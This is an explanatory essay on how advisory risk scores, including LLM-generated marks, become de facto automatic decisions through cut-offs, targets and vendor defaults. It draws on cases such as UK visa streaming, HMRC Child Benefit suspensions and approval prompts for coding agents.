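# How advisory AI scores become automatic decisions through the cut-offs that users set

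## What separates a score, a recommendation and a decision?

Banks, hospitals, courts and government offices use statistical and AI models to score cases. A model estimates, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or a defendant is to miss a court date, and a person sees the estimate and decides what to do. Vendors mostly sell these systems as advisory tools. But the organisation that buys one often ties a cut-off, a routing rule or a daily staff target to the score, which can then determine the outcome without anyone weighing the case.

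A lender sends a loan applicant's details to a scoring product built by another company and gets back a 14% chance of default. Nothing has happened to the applicant yet. The lender's own rule labels scores below 10% "approve", scores from 10% to 20% "refer" and scores above 20% "refuse". It labels the 14% score "refer", so the file goes to a loan officer, who reads the payslips, rings the employer and lends the money. The next applicant scores 23%, which the rule labels "refuse". The lender's software may send the refusal letter within a second, or an officer may get the file first, with the power to lend anyway.

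The 14% is a score, a number or grade that a model gives a case. The 10% and 20% are thresholds (or cut-offs), the values at which the lender starts to treat a case differently. "Refuse" is a recommendation, an action that a rule proposes when applied to the score. The company that built the model is the developer, the lender is the deployer and the loan officer is the reviewer. Usually the developer controls the score, the deployer controls the thresholds and the procedure around them, and the reviewer controls the individual case. So the people who decide what happens at a given score are often not the ones who know most about what it means.

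Use is advisory when the reviewer weighs the output with other evidence and can decide otherwise. A gate is a point in the process where the output alone settles what happens to a case. Software that sends refusal letters is an obvious example, but a step with a human reviewer can also be a gate. Suppose an officer gets 200 "refuse" files a day and confirms 199 of them. The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from what the output proposes, is then 0.5%. The officer is probably doing nominal review, which means signing off on results and almost never changing them. But a careful officer with a very accurate score would also seldom disagree with it, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the officer looked at and for how long.

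### One prediction, many recommendations

The economist Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lays out the possible arrangements as a range with four points, from least to most reliant on the algorithm:

1. People decide with no algorithm at all.
2. People decide, and they see a prediction. (The loan officer sees "14%".)
3. People decide, and they see a prediction and a recommendation. (The officer sees "23%, refuse".)
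4. A rule built on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Albright argues that a prediction and a recommendation differ in kind, because getting from one to the other takes what she calls a "normative mapping". Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, and the model does not supply that threshold. Most discussion of "algorithms" treats the two as the same thing.

For bail decisions in Kentucky, the state's pretrial service scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 points on a checklist of factors such as earlier failures to appear, pending cases and a verified address. A court officer could then tell the judge by phone whether the total made the person low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 and up). In June 2011 a new law kept the scoring but added a recommendation that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. This recommendation covered 90% of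 cases, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the law would have had to recommend no money bail only for scores below 4. A cut-off of 2 would have pointed judges towards more money bail than they were already setting.

A defendant with 8 points has the same predicted risk under all three rules, but the judge receives a recommendation of leniency only under the actual rule. Albright also shows that the recommendation by itself changed what judges did. The choice of cut-off matters more in some settings than in others. The supply of homes fixes how many homeless people get housing, so a score only orders the queue. In bail, whoever sets the cut-off also influences how many people fall on each side of it.

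Suppose a lender earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £4,000 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the chance of default, lending makes money on average when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is more than *p* × 4,000, which means when *p* is below 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%. If a bad loan loses £9,000, the cut-off falls to 10%. The general formula for the cut-off is gain ÷ (gain + loss). The model estimates only *p*. The lender supplies the gain and the loss, and these figures leave out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. Someone who thinks that harm should count would set a higher cut-off, but more data on defaults could not settle how much higher.

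### Two kinds of error, and what a percentage means

Unless predictions are perfect, any cut-off produces two kinds of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default if they got the money. With a cut-off at 20%, the lender refuses 150 people, of whom 60 would have defaulted and 90 would have repaid. The 90 are false positives, people the system wrongly flagged. The 40 defaulters who got loans are false negatives, people the system should have flagged but didn't.

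If the lender moves the cut-off to 10%, with the same model and scores, it refuses 300 people and catches 80 of the defaulters. False negatives fall from 40 to 20, and false positives rise from 90 to 220. Moving a cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better score, or a reviewer who has relevant information that the model lacks.

False positives are also harder to see than false negatives. A lender learns of its false negatives when the loans go bad, but it rarely learns of its false positives, because those applicants never got a loan to repay. Albright's model of bail includes the same asymmetry. A person in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can show that detaining that person was a mistake. Anyone who tunes a threshold using past results therefore sees mainly the false negatives.

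This arithmetic assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a lender makes loans to 200 people whom the model scored at 20%, about 40 should default. If 80 do, the score understates the risk by half, and a lender who refuses applicants at "20%" is refusing them at an actual risk of about 40%. Such a score may still rank everyone correctly. Conversely, a model that gave each of the 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of default would be right on average but useless for telling them apart.

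Many scores come without a probability. A Kentucky judge could learn from the risk levels that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one, but not how risky either was. A judge who hears "moderate" and imagines a 40% chance of trouble cannot tell from the label if that figure is wrong.

### Allocating applications, or deciding them?

The definitions look tidy on a loan application. They were much harder to apply in a long argument over British visas.

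From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with what it called a streaming tool. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, described how it worked in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). Clerks entered each application, and the tool used a decision tree of yes/no questions to rate it Green, Amber or Red, for low, medium or high risk. An entry clearance officer then granted or refused the visa. When campaigners challenged the tool in 2020, a Home Office spokesperson told the Guardian that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service.

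That is right on paper, and it would put the tool at the second point of Albright's range. But the Home Office also tied daily targets and management checks to the colours. It expected an officer in Croydon to decide 75 Green visitor applications a day, or 35 Amber, or 25 Red. On a seven-hour day, that leaves between five and six minutes for a Green case and about 17 for a Red one. Managers had to check decisions that went against the colour, which meant a refused Green or a granted Red. Outside general quality sampling, they did not have to check decisions that agreed with it, so agreeing meant less work for everyone in the office.

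The checking rule also turned a Red rating into a recommendation to refuse, despite its official description. A pure risk estimate does not include a proposed outcome, so a decision cannot deviate from it. But the office treated granting a Red-rated application as a deviation that needed a second look. Managers told Bolt's inspectors that the colour was simply an indicator of risk, yet when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them.

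Bolt warned of a "risk" that the tool "becomes a de facto decision-making tool", and his figures suggest the risk was greatest for Green applications. In January and February 2017 Croydon granted 96.4% of 13,560 Green visitor applications, 81.1% of 3,662 Amber ones and 48.6% of 6,421 Red ones. A Red rating did not settle the outcome, since almost half of those applicants got visas. Bolt's office reached a similar conclusion in February 2020, in ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*. Inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse Red applications automatically. But they heard that Croydon was now granting 99.5% of Green ones, and found it "less clear" that officers were judging all of those on their merits. The Home Office had strongly rebutted the 2017 warning.

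The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants brought the legal challenge, with the campaigning law group Foxglove acting for it. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), Foxglove argued that a Red rating primed officers to give more weight to evidence against the applicant, and it pointed to the gap in success rates between Red and Green. Foxglove also cited the 2017 inspection as finding that the tool *had become* a de facto decision-making tool, which goes further than what Bolt wrote. The gap alone is weak evidence of priming, because a tool that predicted refusals well would produce one even if officers never saw the colours. Separating the two explanations would require a batch of decisions made with the colours hidden.

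Foxglove's other argument, about nationality, is harder to answer. Nationality fed into the rating, and applicants from nationalities on a "suspect" list automatically got Red. A nationality could get onto that list through a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals. A Red rating could raise the chance of refusal, and refusals could then justify more Red ratings for that nationality. To the extent that this happened, the tool was predicting refusals that it had helped to cause.

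The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory, but in August 2020, before any hearing, it announced that it would stop using the tool. No court ruled on whether the tool allocated or decided.

The same disagreement continues over the current system, which labels applications "complex" or "non-complex". The Home Office again maintains that it is not a decision-making tool. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the system routed 21.2% of 4.2 million visitor applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. On most routes, complex applications go to a more senior grade of officer. For visitor visas, officers have a target of 22 to 35 complex decisions a day, against 35 to 80 non-complex ones. Staff insisted that they consider every application individually. The inspectors agreed that the system made the work more efficient, but observed that routing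 affects how much scrutiny an application gets.

An officer may make every visa decision while the software alone determines which queue an application joins, and so how long anyone spends on it. In the terms used above, such a system is a gate for scrutiny and advisory for the visa, so whether it "makes the decision" has to be answered separately for each.

### Systems that take over part of a decision

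In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, the legal scholar Palmiotto (2024) starts from the streaming tool and argues that the law's test is too blunt. The special safeguards in EU data protection law (Article 22 of the GDPR) depend on whether a decision is *solely* automated. Drawing on a survey by the researcher Derya Ozkul, she found that the systems European migration and asylum authorities use rarely replace the official, but instead split the decision into segments and automate some of them. A meaningful human role at the end is enough to take the whole process outside those safeguards, even when an earlier automated segment caused the harm.

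Palmiotto therefore adds three categories to the solely automated decision, based on what officials do with the output. In automated triage, the system sorts cases and directs them to staff. The UK's post-Brexit settlement scheme for EU residents, for example, sent more complex applications to more senior caseworkers. In automated suspicion, the system flags people for investigation. Her main example is a Home Office tool for detecting sham marriages, where a high-risk rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days before the wedding. Automated evidence is output that helps prove a fact. Germany's asylum office runs recordings of applicants' speech through dialect software and puts the result, such as 60% Levantine Arabic, in the case file.

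Rules on suspicion and evidence existed long before the software did, and Palmiotto argues that they should apply whether or not a decision counts as automated. Even when the suspicion or evidence comes from a program, the suspicion has to be reasonable and based on the individual's circumstances, and the person has to be able to see and contest the evidence against them.

The categories overlap. Palmiotto treats visa streaming mainly as triage, yet a Red rating brought extra scrutiny, which is close to her own description of suspicion, and she mentions the tool again under evidence. She accepts this and says that one system can play several roles. A more serious limit is that the taxonomy identifies an output's role but doesn't measure its influence on the decision. A dialect result in an asylum file would be automated evidence whether it led the caseworker to refuse the claim or the caseworker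 barely glanced at it. Measuring that influence requires the kind of figures that Bolt collected in Croydon: how often officials go against the output, how many minutes they have for each case, and who checks them when they disagree.

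## How does advice become an automatic rule without anyone deciding that it should?

Someone usually makes a smaller decision that lets the score settle cases, without considering whether it should. For example, an office may be short of experienced staff, a merchant may leave a setting unchanged, or a programmer may need a number for an if-statement. The model can stay the same, which is one reason its developer may never hear about the change in how it is used.

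### A flag for checking becomes a reason to stop paying

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose it, but some never report the move. In 2024 HMRC began checking claimants against Home Office records of airline passengers, and the Home Office flagged anyone who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The Home Office also advised that the records could not establish residence on their own. They show that someone planned to fly, so a parent who cancels a trip can appear to have left the country.

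The National Audit Office, in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), followed the scheme from its pilot to its rollout. In the pilot, experienced compliance staff looked up each flagged person in the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that they still had a UK job. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC waited for this check before it opened an enquiry, suspended the payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of these claimants ineligible.

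HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit for the rollout in August 2025. They were not free in time, so it used temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May, operations, analysis and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped. No senior official owned the scheme, and nobody formally assessed how the move would affect claimants. In an answer published by UK Parliament (2025), the government gave a more general reason, saying that HMRC had left the check out of around 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process".

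HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused the scheme. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 13,700 of the families involved had wrongly lost their payments and about 9,600 were ineligible. Families in Northern Ireland were affected particularly badly, because people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border seemed never to have returned.

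In the pilot, HMRC had also suspended payments before hearing from the claimant, so a flag had a serious consequence from the start. But an experienced employee checked the flag before payments stopped. Once the workshop moved that check, a match that the Home Office had offered as a starting point for enquiries was enough to stop a family's payments.

### Why a review cut-off makes a bad refusal cut-off

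It makes sense to check cases that are probably fine, because checking takes little effort, but refusing a case can do serious harm and needs much stronger grounds. An organisation that sets a cut-off for checking cases and then uses it to refuse them is refusing people on evidence that justified only a check.

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a case is bad, *M* the cost of missing a bad case, *W* the cost of a wrong refusal and *r* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

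- Letting the case through costs *p* × *M* on average. Reviewing it costs *r*. So review pays when *p* is above *r* ÷ *M*.
- Refusing the case automatically costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. This beats letting it through when *p* is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*), which is the earlier gain ÷ (gain + loss) formula.

For the earlier lender, *M* = 4, *W* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, in units of £1,000, so a review costs £100. Review costs less on average than approval when the risk is above 2.5%, and automatic refusal costs less than approval when it is above 20%. An applicant with a 5% risk costs the lender £200 on average if it approves the application, £100 if an officer reviews the file, and £950 if the software refuses. If the lender reuses the 2.5% cut-off for automatic refusal, the software will refuse this applicant, which is by far the most expensive of the three options.

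Even the 20% cut-off is too low when a reviewer is available, because it comes from comparing refusal only with automatic approval. Refusing is better than reviewing when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *r*, which with these costs means a risk above 90%. A lender with good reviewers should therefore send them every application with a risk between 2.5% and 90%.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 500 are bad risks. The 2.5% cut-off flags 400 of the bad applicants and 950 good ones. If competent reviewers read the flagged files, the 950 good applicants get their loans after a few days' wait, but if the cut-off has become an automatic rule, the lender refuses them. For comparison, suppose 320 bad and 330 good applicants score above 20%, a proper cut-off for refusal.

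| What the lender does | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 0 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Reviews everyone above 2.5% | 0 | 100 | 1,350 | 535 |
| Refuses everyone above 2.5% | 950 | 100 | 0 | 1,350 |
| Refuses everyone above 20% | 330 | 180 | 0 | 1,050 |

The reused cut-off costs two and a half times as much as review, but it still costs less than having no model. A manager who compares it with the time before the model will therefore conclude that it works. It looks even better if the lender leaves wrong refusals, which are hard to see, out of its accounts. The cut-off then appears to cost 400 and review 535, so dismissing the reviewers appears to save 135.

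The same arithmetic applies to HMRC's practice of suspending payments first instead of paying until the enquiry ended. HMRC suspended payments to about 0.6 eligible claimants for every ineligible one in the pilot, and about 1.4 in the rollout. So in the rollout, suspending first was worthwhile only if paying an ineligible family for a few more weeks did at least 1.4 times as much harm as leaving an eligible family without payments for a few weeks. The amount of money is the same in both cases, and losing it probably harms a family that lives on it more than it harms the Treasury.

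The true ratio may be worse than 1.4. HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply, and the letter it sent about trips to most European countries was 14 pages long, with over 70 questions. Some of the families counted as ineligible may have given up on the form. For the second rollout in March 2026, HMRC put the payroll check back at the start and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any payments.

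### Ranked lists, staff targets and vendor defaults

HMRC at least had a visible rule. A ranked list can become a gate with no cut-off written down anywhere.

Employers including Microsoft and PayPal use Eightfold's hiring software. Nobody disputes that it scores candidates from zero to five on how well they fit a job (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*). But the job seekers' complaint, quoted in the National Law Review, alleges that lower-ranked candidates "are often discarded before a human being ever looks at their ...". Eightfold says the allegations have no merit, and no court has ruled on them.

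Whatever happened at Eightfold's customers, a score can become an automatic rule without any bad intent. Suppose a recruiter has 400 applications and time to read 40. She sorts them by score, reads from the top and stops after the 40th, when she has enough people to interview. The 40th applicant's score has become the cut-off. If the next job attracts 800 people and she again reads 40, the cut-off rises, and a candidate whose score of 3.6 got a careful reading last month goes unread this month. An auditor who checked every settings page would not find this cut-off, and the vendor could correctly say that its software rejects nobody.

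Managers can push staff who do open the files to agree with the model. The pressure was mild at the visa office in Croydon, where managers checked the decisions that went against the colour rating and mostly left the others alone. A US company reportedly used a blunter numerical target, telling staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length forecast by its nH Predict algorithm.

A target for how often reviewers agree with a score can look like quality control. Suppose the score marks 200 applications a month for refusal, but 40 of them should be approved. A manager who has heard that the score is accurate asks for 95% agreement, which allows 10 overrides. A reviewer who spots all 40 errors must let 30 of them stand or miss the target. The written procedure still describes the score as advice and lets the reviewer overrule it.

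When a product comes with a default threshold, the deployer may never choose one. The payments company Stripe has a fraud product, Radar, that scores card payments from 0 (least risky) to 100. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, a score of 65 or above counts as elevated risk by default and 75 or above as highest risk, though merchants can change both thresholds. *Fraud prevention rules* includes a rule that blocks every highest-risk payment. Stripe now calls the rule deprecated but lists it as enabled by default. *Risk setting and risk controls* adds that the rule is probably still running for merchants who once set their own blocking threshold.

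Payments in the elevated band go through by default. Merchants can check them afterwards in a review queue, but Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* states that access to the queue depends on the merchant's plan. A merchant who chooses a plan without the queue therefore has no advisory band, because every score leads directly to an accepted or blocked payment without human review.

Automatic blocking is a sensible way to handle card fraud, since nobody can review a payment while the customer waits. But the cut-off should depend on *W* and *M*, which vary from shop to shop. It is odd, then, that a jeweller who loses a ring to a stolen card starts with the same cut-off of 75 as a software seller who loses a download. Police forces have the same problem, with much more at stake, when they leave face-matching software at its default similarity level.

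### Code that branches on a language model's number

A credit score comes from a model built to predict default and usually tested for that purpose. But a programmer can ask a general-purpose language model to score almost anything, then write a line of code that acts on the number. The company that made the model never offered a "candidate score" or a "refund risk", so it hasn't documented what a score of 3 means.

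*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) gives a small example from an experiment with invented interview answers. A language model marks each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria, and code averages the marks. A mean of 3.0 or more produces "advance", 1.5 or less produces "do not advance", and anything between produces "defer". If the marks are whole numbers, a total of 8 produces "defer", and one more mark on one criterion changes the result to "advance".

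This code advanced or rejected 71% of 216 test answers and deferred the rest. Alsayed treats the results as experimental assessments, not hiring decisions. But an employer that copied the design would need somebody to read the deferred 29%. If nobody had time, the obvious fix would be to replace the two cut-offs with one in the middle, which a programmer could do in a minute.

Alsayed also distinguishes evidence that a candidate did something badly from a lack of evidence either way. A short answer may earn a 1 because it shows bad practice or because it shows very little. The code receives the same 1 in both cases, but a reviewer who reads the answer can tell which reason applies and ask another question.

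Some developers try to train models to defer uncertain cases. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, argues that a model's output becomes a "control signal", rather than just a label, once other software acts on it. He trained a model to choose among YES, NO and TBD, where TBD means that the evidence is insufficient and the case should go to a person or some other fallback. The deployer then sets a minimum probability for acting, and if none of the three options reaches it, the case also becomes TBD.

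The deployer can change that minimum without retraining the model. Chandrasekaran presents this as an advantage because a cautious workplace can raise the minimum to send more cases to people, but a deployer can just as easily lower it to send fewer. The three probabilities add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least a third, and setting the minimum at 33% switches off the fallback entirely. People then see only the cases where TBD gets the highest probability. Chandrasekaran wants deployers to record each threshold as a policy, which would at least show when the fallback was switched off.

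### AI agents whose users stop approving each step

An AI agent that writes software recommends commands, such as deleting a file or installing a package, and the user approves or rejects each one. Users can also tell the agent to stop asking, and usage data from 2026 show how many do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, which cover the company's own programming agent. Users approved 97% of individual requests. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that can change almost anything on a computer), and 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions already bypassed. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands through. Most of these rules were very broad. A user who allows every Python command, for example,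 has allowed nearly everything, because a Python program can do almost anything.

Experienced users also tend to use automatic approval more often. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, about 20% of new users' sessions had full automatic approval, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and the strategy may work well for a file that the user can restore. It doesn't help with a command that cannot be undone, because the user steps in after it has run.

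Like the loan officer's 199 confirmations out of 200, an approval rate of 97% does not prove that people had stopped reading, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic offers two pieces of evidence to help separate these explanations. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to say no to a different kind of question. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and showed each of them a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

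The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people probably do better on their own computers. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic checker that was replacing the prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic checker the default on most of its individual and team plans. The checker allows or blocks each command, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Users had already been automating approval by clicking "don't ask again", and the checker made this automation official, with a published error rate. Unlike HMRC's workshop, Anthropic knew it was choosing whether a person or a machine would make the decision.

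### The same cut-off can start to do something else

The effect of a threshold can also change even if nobody adjusts it. A reviewer who knows the work may notice that the flagged cases have begun to look strange, but when cases are decided automatically, there is no reviewer to notice.

One cause is a change in the people being scored. In the loan example, if only 250 of the 10,000 applicants are bad risks in a better year, a cut-off that still flags 80% of the bad applicants and 10% of the good ones will flag 200 bad and 975 good. A gate that refused about 2.4 good applicants for every bad one in the first year now refuses nearly five. Total refusals fall from 1,350 to 1,175, which is unlikely to alarm anyone.

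Something similar happened at HMRC. The pilot used absences from the previous 12 months, but the rollout used the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this change and found out only after the rollout had begun. It had been monitoring the share of claimants who matched, which was about the same as before, according to the National Audit Office. The five-year window presumably caught more families who had been abroad but returned long ago. It is unclear how much this contributed to the errors, because HMRC had also moved the payroll check.

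Frequent updates to language models are another cause. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. He compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed in all five. It fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. At a school with a pass mark of 600, an essay that got 700 before the Sonnet update would fail after it if its mark fell by the average amount. The school might have little choice about updating, because providers can withdraw access to a model, as one did during Sunkavalli's study.

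Developers often test an automatic marker by reporting how well its marks correlate with human marks, but this would have missed the difference in strictness. Correlation shows whether a model puts essays in roughly the right order, and it stays the same if the model takes 150 points off every essay. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest marked 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. With the older Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays failed although their human marks were high enough to pass. After Sunkavalli adjusted the model's marks using 100 essays that people had marked, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed although their human marks were too low. The human marks came from practice websites and are imperfect, but the errors are too large for that to explain them.

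Switching suppliers has the same effect. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models ranked short answers in largely the same order, but GPT gave the highest marks on average and Qianwen the lowest. With a fixed cut-off of 3.0, the answers Qianwen passed were more often right, but it also failed more answers that deserved to pass.

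### Scores that bunch, and scores that vary

Language models also tend to repeat a few confidence scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values accounted for at least 78% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of them, and 79% of those answers were correct.

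Suppose a company sends out GPT-5.2's answers automatically when their confidence is 95 or more, and someone raises the cut-off to 96 to be a little safer. On questions like these, 42% of all answers would move to the review queue. Lowering the cut-off from 94 to 91 might change almost nothing. With scores like these, moving a cut-off by a point or two can have no effect or can change how a large share of the answers are handled. Dai and Wang got somewhat more informative answers with a scale from 0 to 20, although the models still tended to give round numbers, even on odd ranges such as 0 to 73.

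The same model can also give the same case different scores on different runs. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 geometry papers from a Belgian engineering entrance exam four times. Its scores were extremely consistent by the usual standards, with a reliability coefficient of 0.99 out of 1 and an average difference between two runs of 0.58 points out of 40. Even so, 23 candidates (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average score was 19.88, close to the pass mark of 20.

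Human examiners are inconsistent too, and on these papers the model's marks differed from the human marks by about 1.9 points, three times as much as they differed between runs. So switching from the model to a human marker is more likely to affect a candidate near the cut-off than rerunning the model. But a school that runs the model once sees only a mark of 19.5 and cannot tell that another run would have given 20.5. A person who reads both papers would treat the two marks as the same, whereas an automatic cut-off between them gives one candidate a university place and rejects the other.

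Averages can hide large changes in individual results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others. When the evaluation was repeated with nothing changed, the overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. That inconsistency is fine for ranking chatbots by their overall scores, but bad for deciding 1,000 people's applications one at a time.

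A common remedy for verdicts that flip is to set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero. This helps only partly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), zero temperature cut the share of verdicts that flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models are now old, but the remaining flips probably come from how providers run models on their servers, for example in batches with other customers' requests, which a deployer cannot control.

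How much the scores vary also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports nearly identical marks across zero-temperature runs for structured physics questions. For essays, only about 10% of the marks were the same every time. The model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still ranked the essays in much the same order on each run, with a correlation of about 0.85, but the correlation between its order and the human order was only about 0.1. Averaging several runs would have made these marks steadier but no more accurate.

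When scores rank cases properly, the cases whose verdicts change between runs are easy to find. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a marking criterion, and a cut-off of 0.5 turned this into a yes or no. Over five runs on a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once. All of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A deployer could send cases in that band to a person, but an if-statement with one cut-off treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99.

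### Automatic for some people and not for others

A single process can include both a gate and real review. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that many processes have several stages, and that a process with plenty of human input overall can still be fully automated for some people. They call this multi-stage profiling. They were writing about EU data protection law, but the observation matters under any law.

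In HMRC's pilot, for example, the payroll check covered only employees. HMRC knew when it designed the pilot that self-employed parents, who pay tax in another way, would not show up in it. When airline records wrongly flagged an employed parent, there was a fair chance that an experienced official would notice the job and drop the case. For a self-employed parent with the same cancelled flight, even good reviewers had no payroll record to look up, so the flag led straight to a suspended payment.

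Hiring can split in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. Software rejects the 700 with the lowest scores, and recruiters read the other 300 applications carefully and overrule the score in 60 cases. The company can truthfully say that its recruiters overrule the score one time in five, even though no one overruled it for any of the 700 applicants the software rejected.

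Binns and Veale raise four more complications, which Mireille Hildebrandt sets out in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. First, it may be unclear which step is "the decision". Second, an early automated step can rule out an outcome before any person gets involved, as when a recruiter cannot interview an applicant whose file never reached her. Third, the same step can be trivial for one person and serious for another, so it matters whether one judges it by what it *could* do to people or by what it did to a particular applicant. Fourth, a habit of looking only at the last step takes attention away from the earlier ones.

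Child Benefit shows why that habit is a problem. If the decision was HMRC's final ruling on eligibility, claimants could send evidence first, and most of the families who turned out to be eligible kept their benefit. But if the decision was the suspension, a match in the airline records had settled it before anyone at HMRC checked whether the claimant had a job in the UK. By mid-November 2025, HMRC had completed about 76% of the enquiries into families who turned out to be eligible. The rest were still waiting for an answer at least two weeks after HMRC had stopped opening new cases.

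## Why do reviewers who may overrule a score so often follow it?

A loan officer who confirms 199 of 200 files marked "refuse" may have stopped reading them, or the score may be very accurate. She may also read every file, doubt a few of the refusals and confirm them anyway, because she won't get into trouble for a refusal that the score recommended.

Each of these three explanations would show up differently in a study. If reviewers have stopped checking, they will accept scores that contradict the evidence, even when nobody could blame them for disagreeing. If they are protecting themselves, a new recommendation will change their decisions even though it gives them no new information. If the score is usually right, overruling it will mostly make the results worse. Researchers have found some support for all three.

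### Students who stopped watching the gauges

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of following automated output without checking it enough. Much of the early work on it came from aviation, where the industry had automated cockpits to reduce human error and researchers wanted to know whether automation was causing new errors.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment she published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they had to press a particular button when a gauge entered a red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map. The eight flights included 100 of these events.

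Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed 12 times. It did not announce six of the events, and it gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, whereas students without it missed 3% of the same events. Missing something because the automation missed it is an omission error. Students with the aid also acted on wrong instructions 65% of the time, which is a commission error. Only one of the 39 students followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

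Fear of blame can hardly explain this, because the researchers had told the students which instruments to believe. Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain it either, because the students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81% of the events, when it had announced 94%. Skitka also found that students who felt the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this feeling only after the experiment, and those who had missed a lot may have been looking for a way to explain their errors.

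The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. If they had relied on it equally at any error rate, they would have done better without it only if it was wrong on more than about 20% of events.

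That calculation treats every event as equally important, which is more reasonable for a button-pressing task than for flying a plane. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had heard beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a later questionnaire, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

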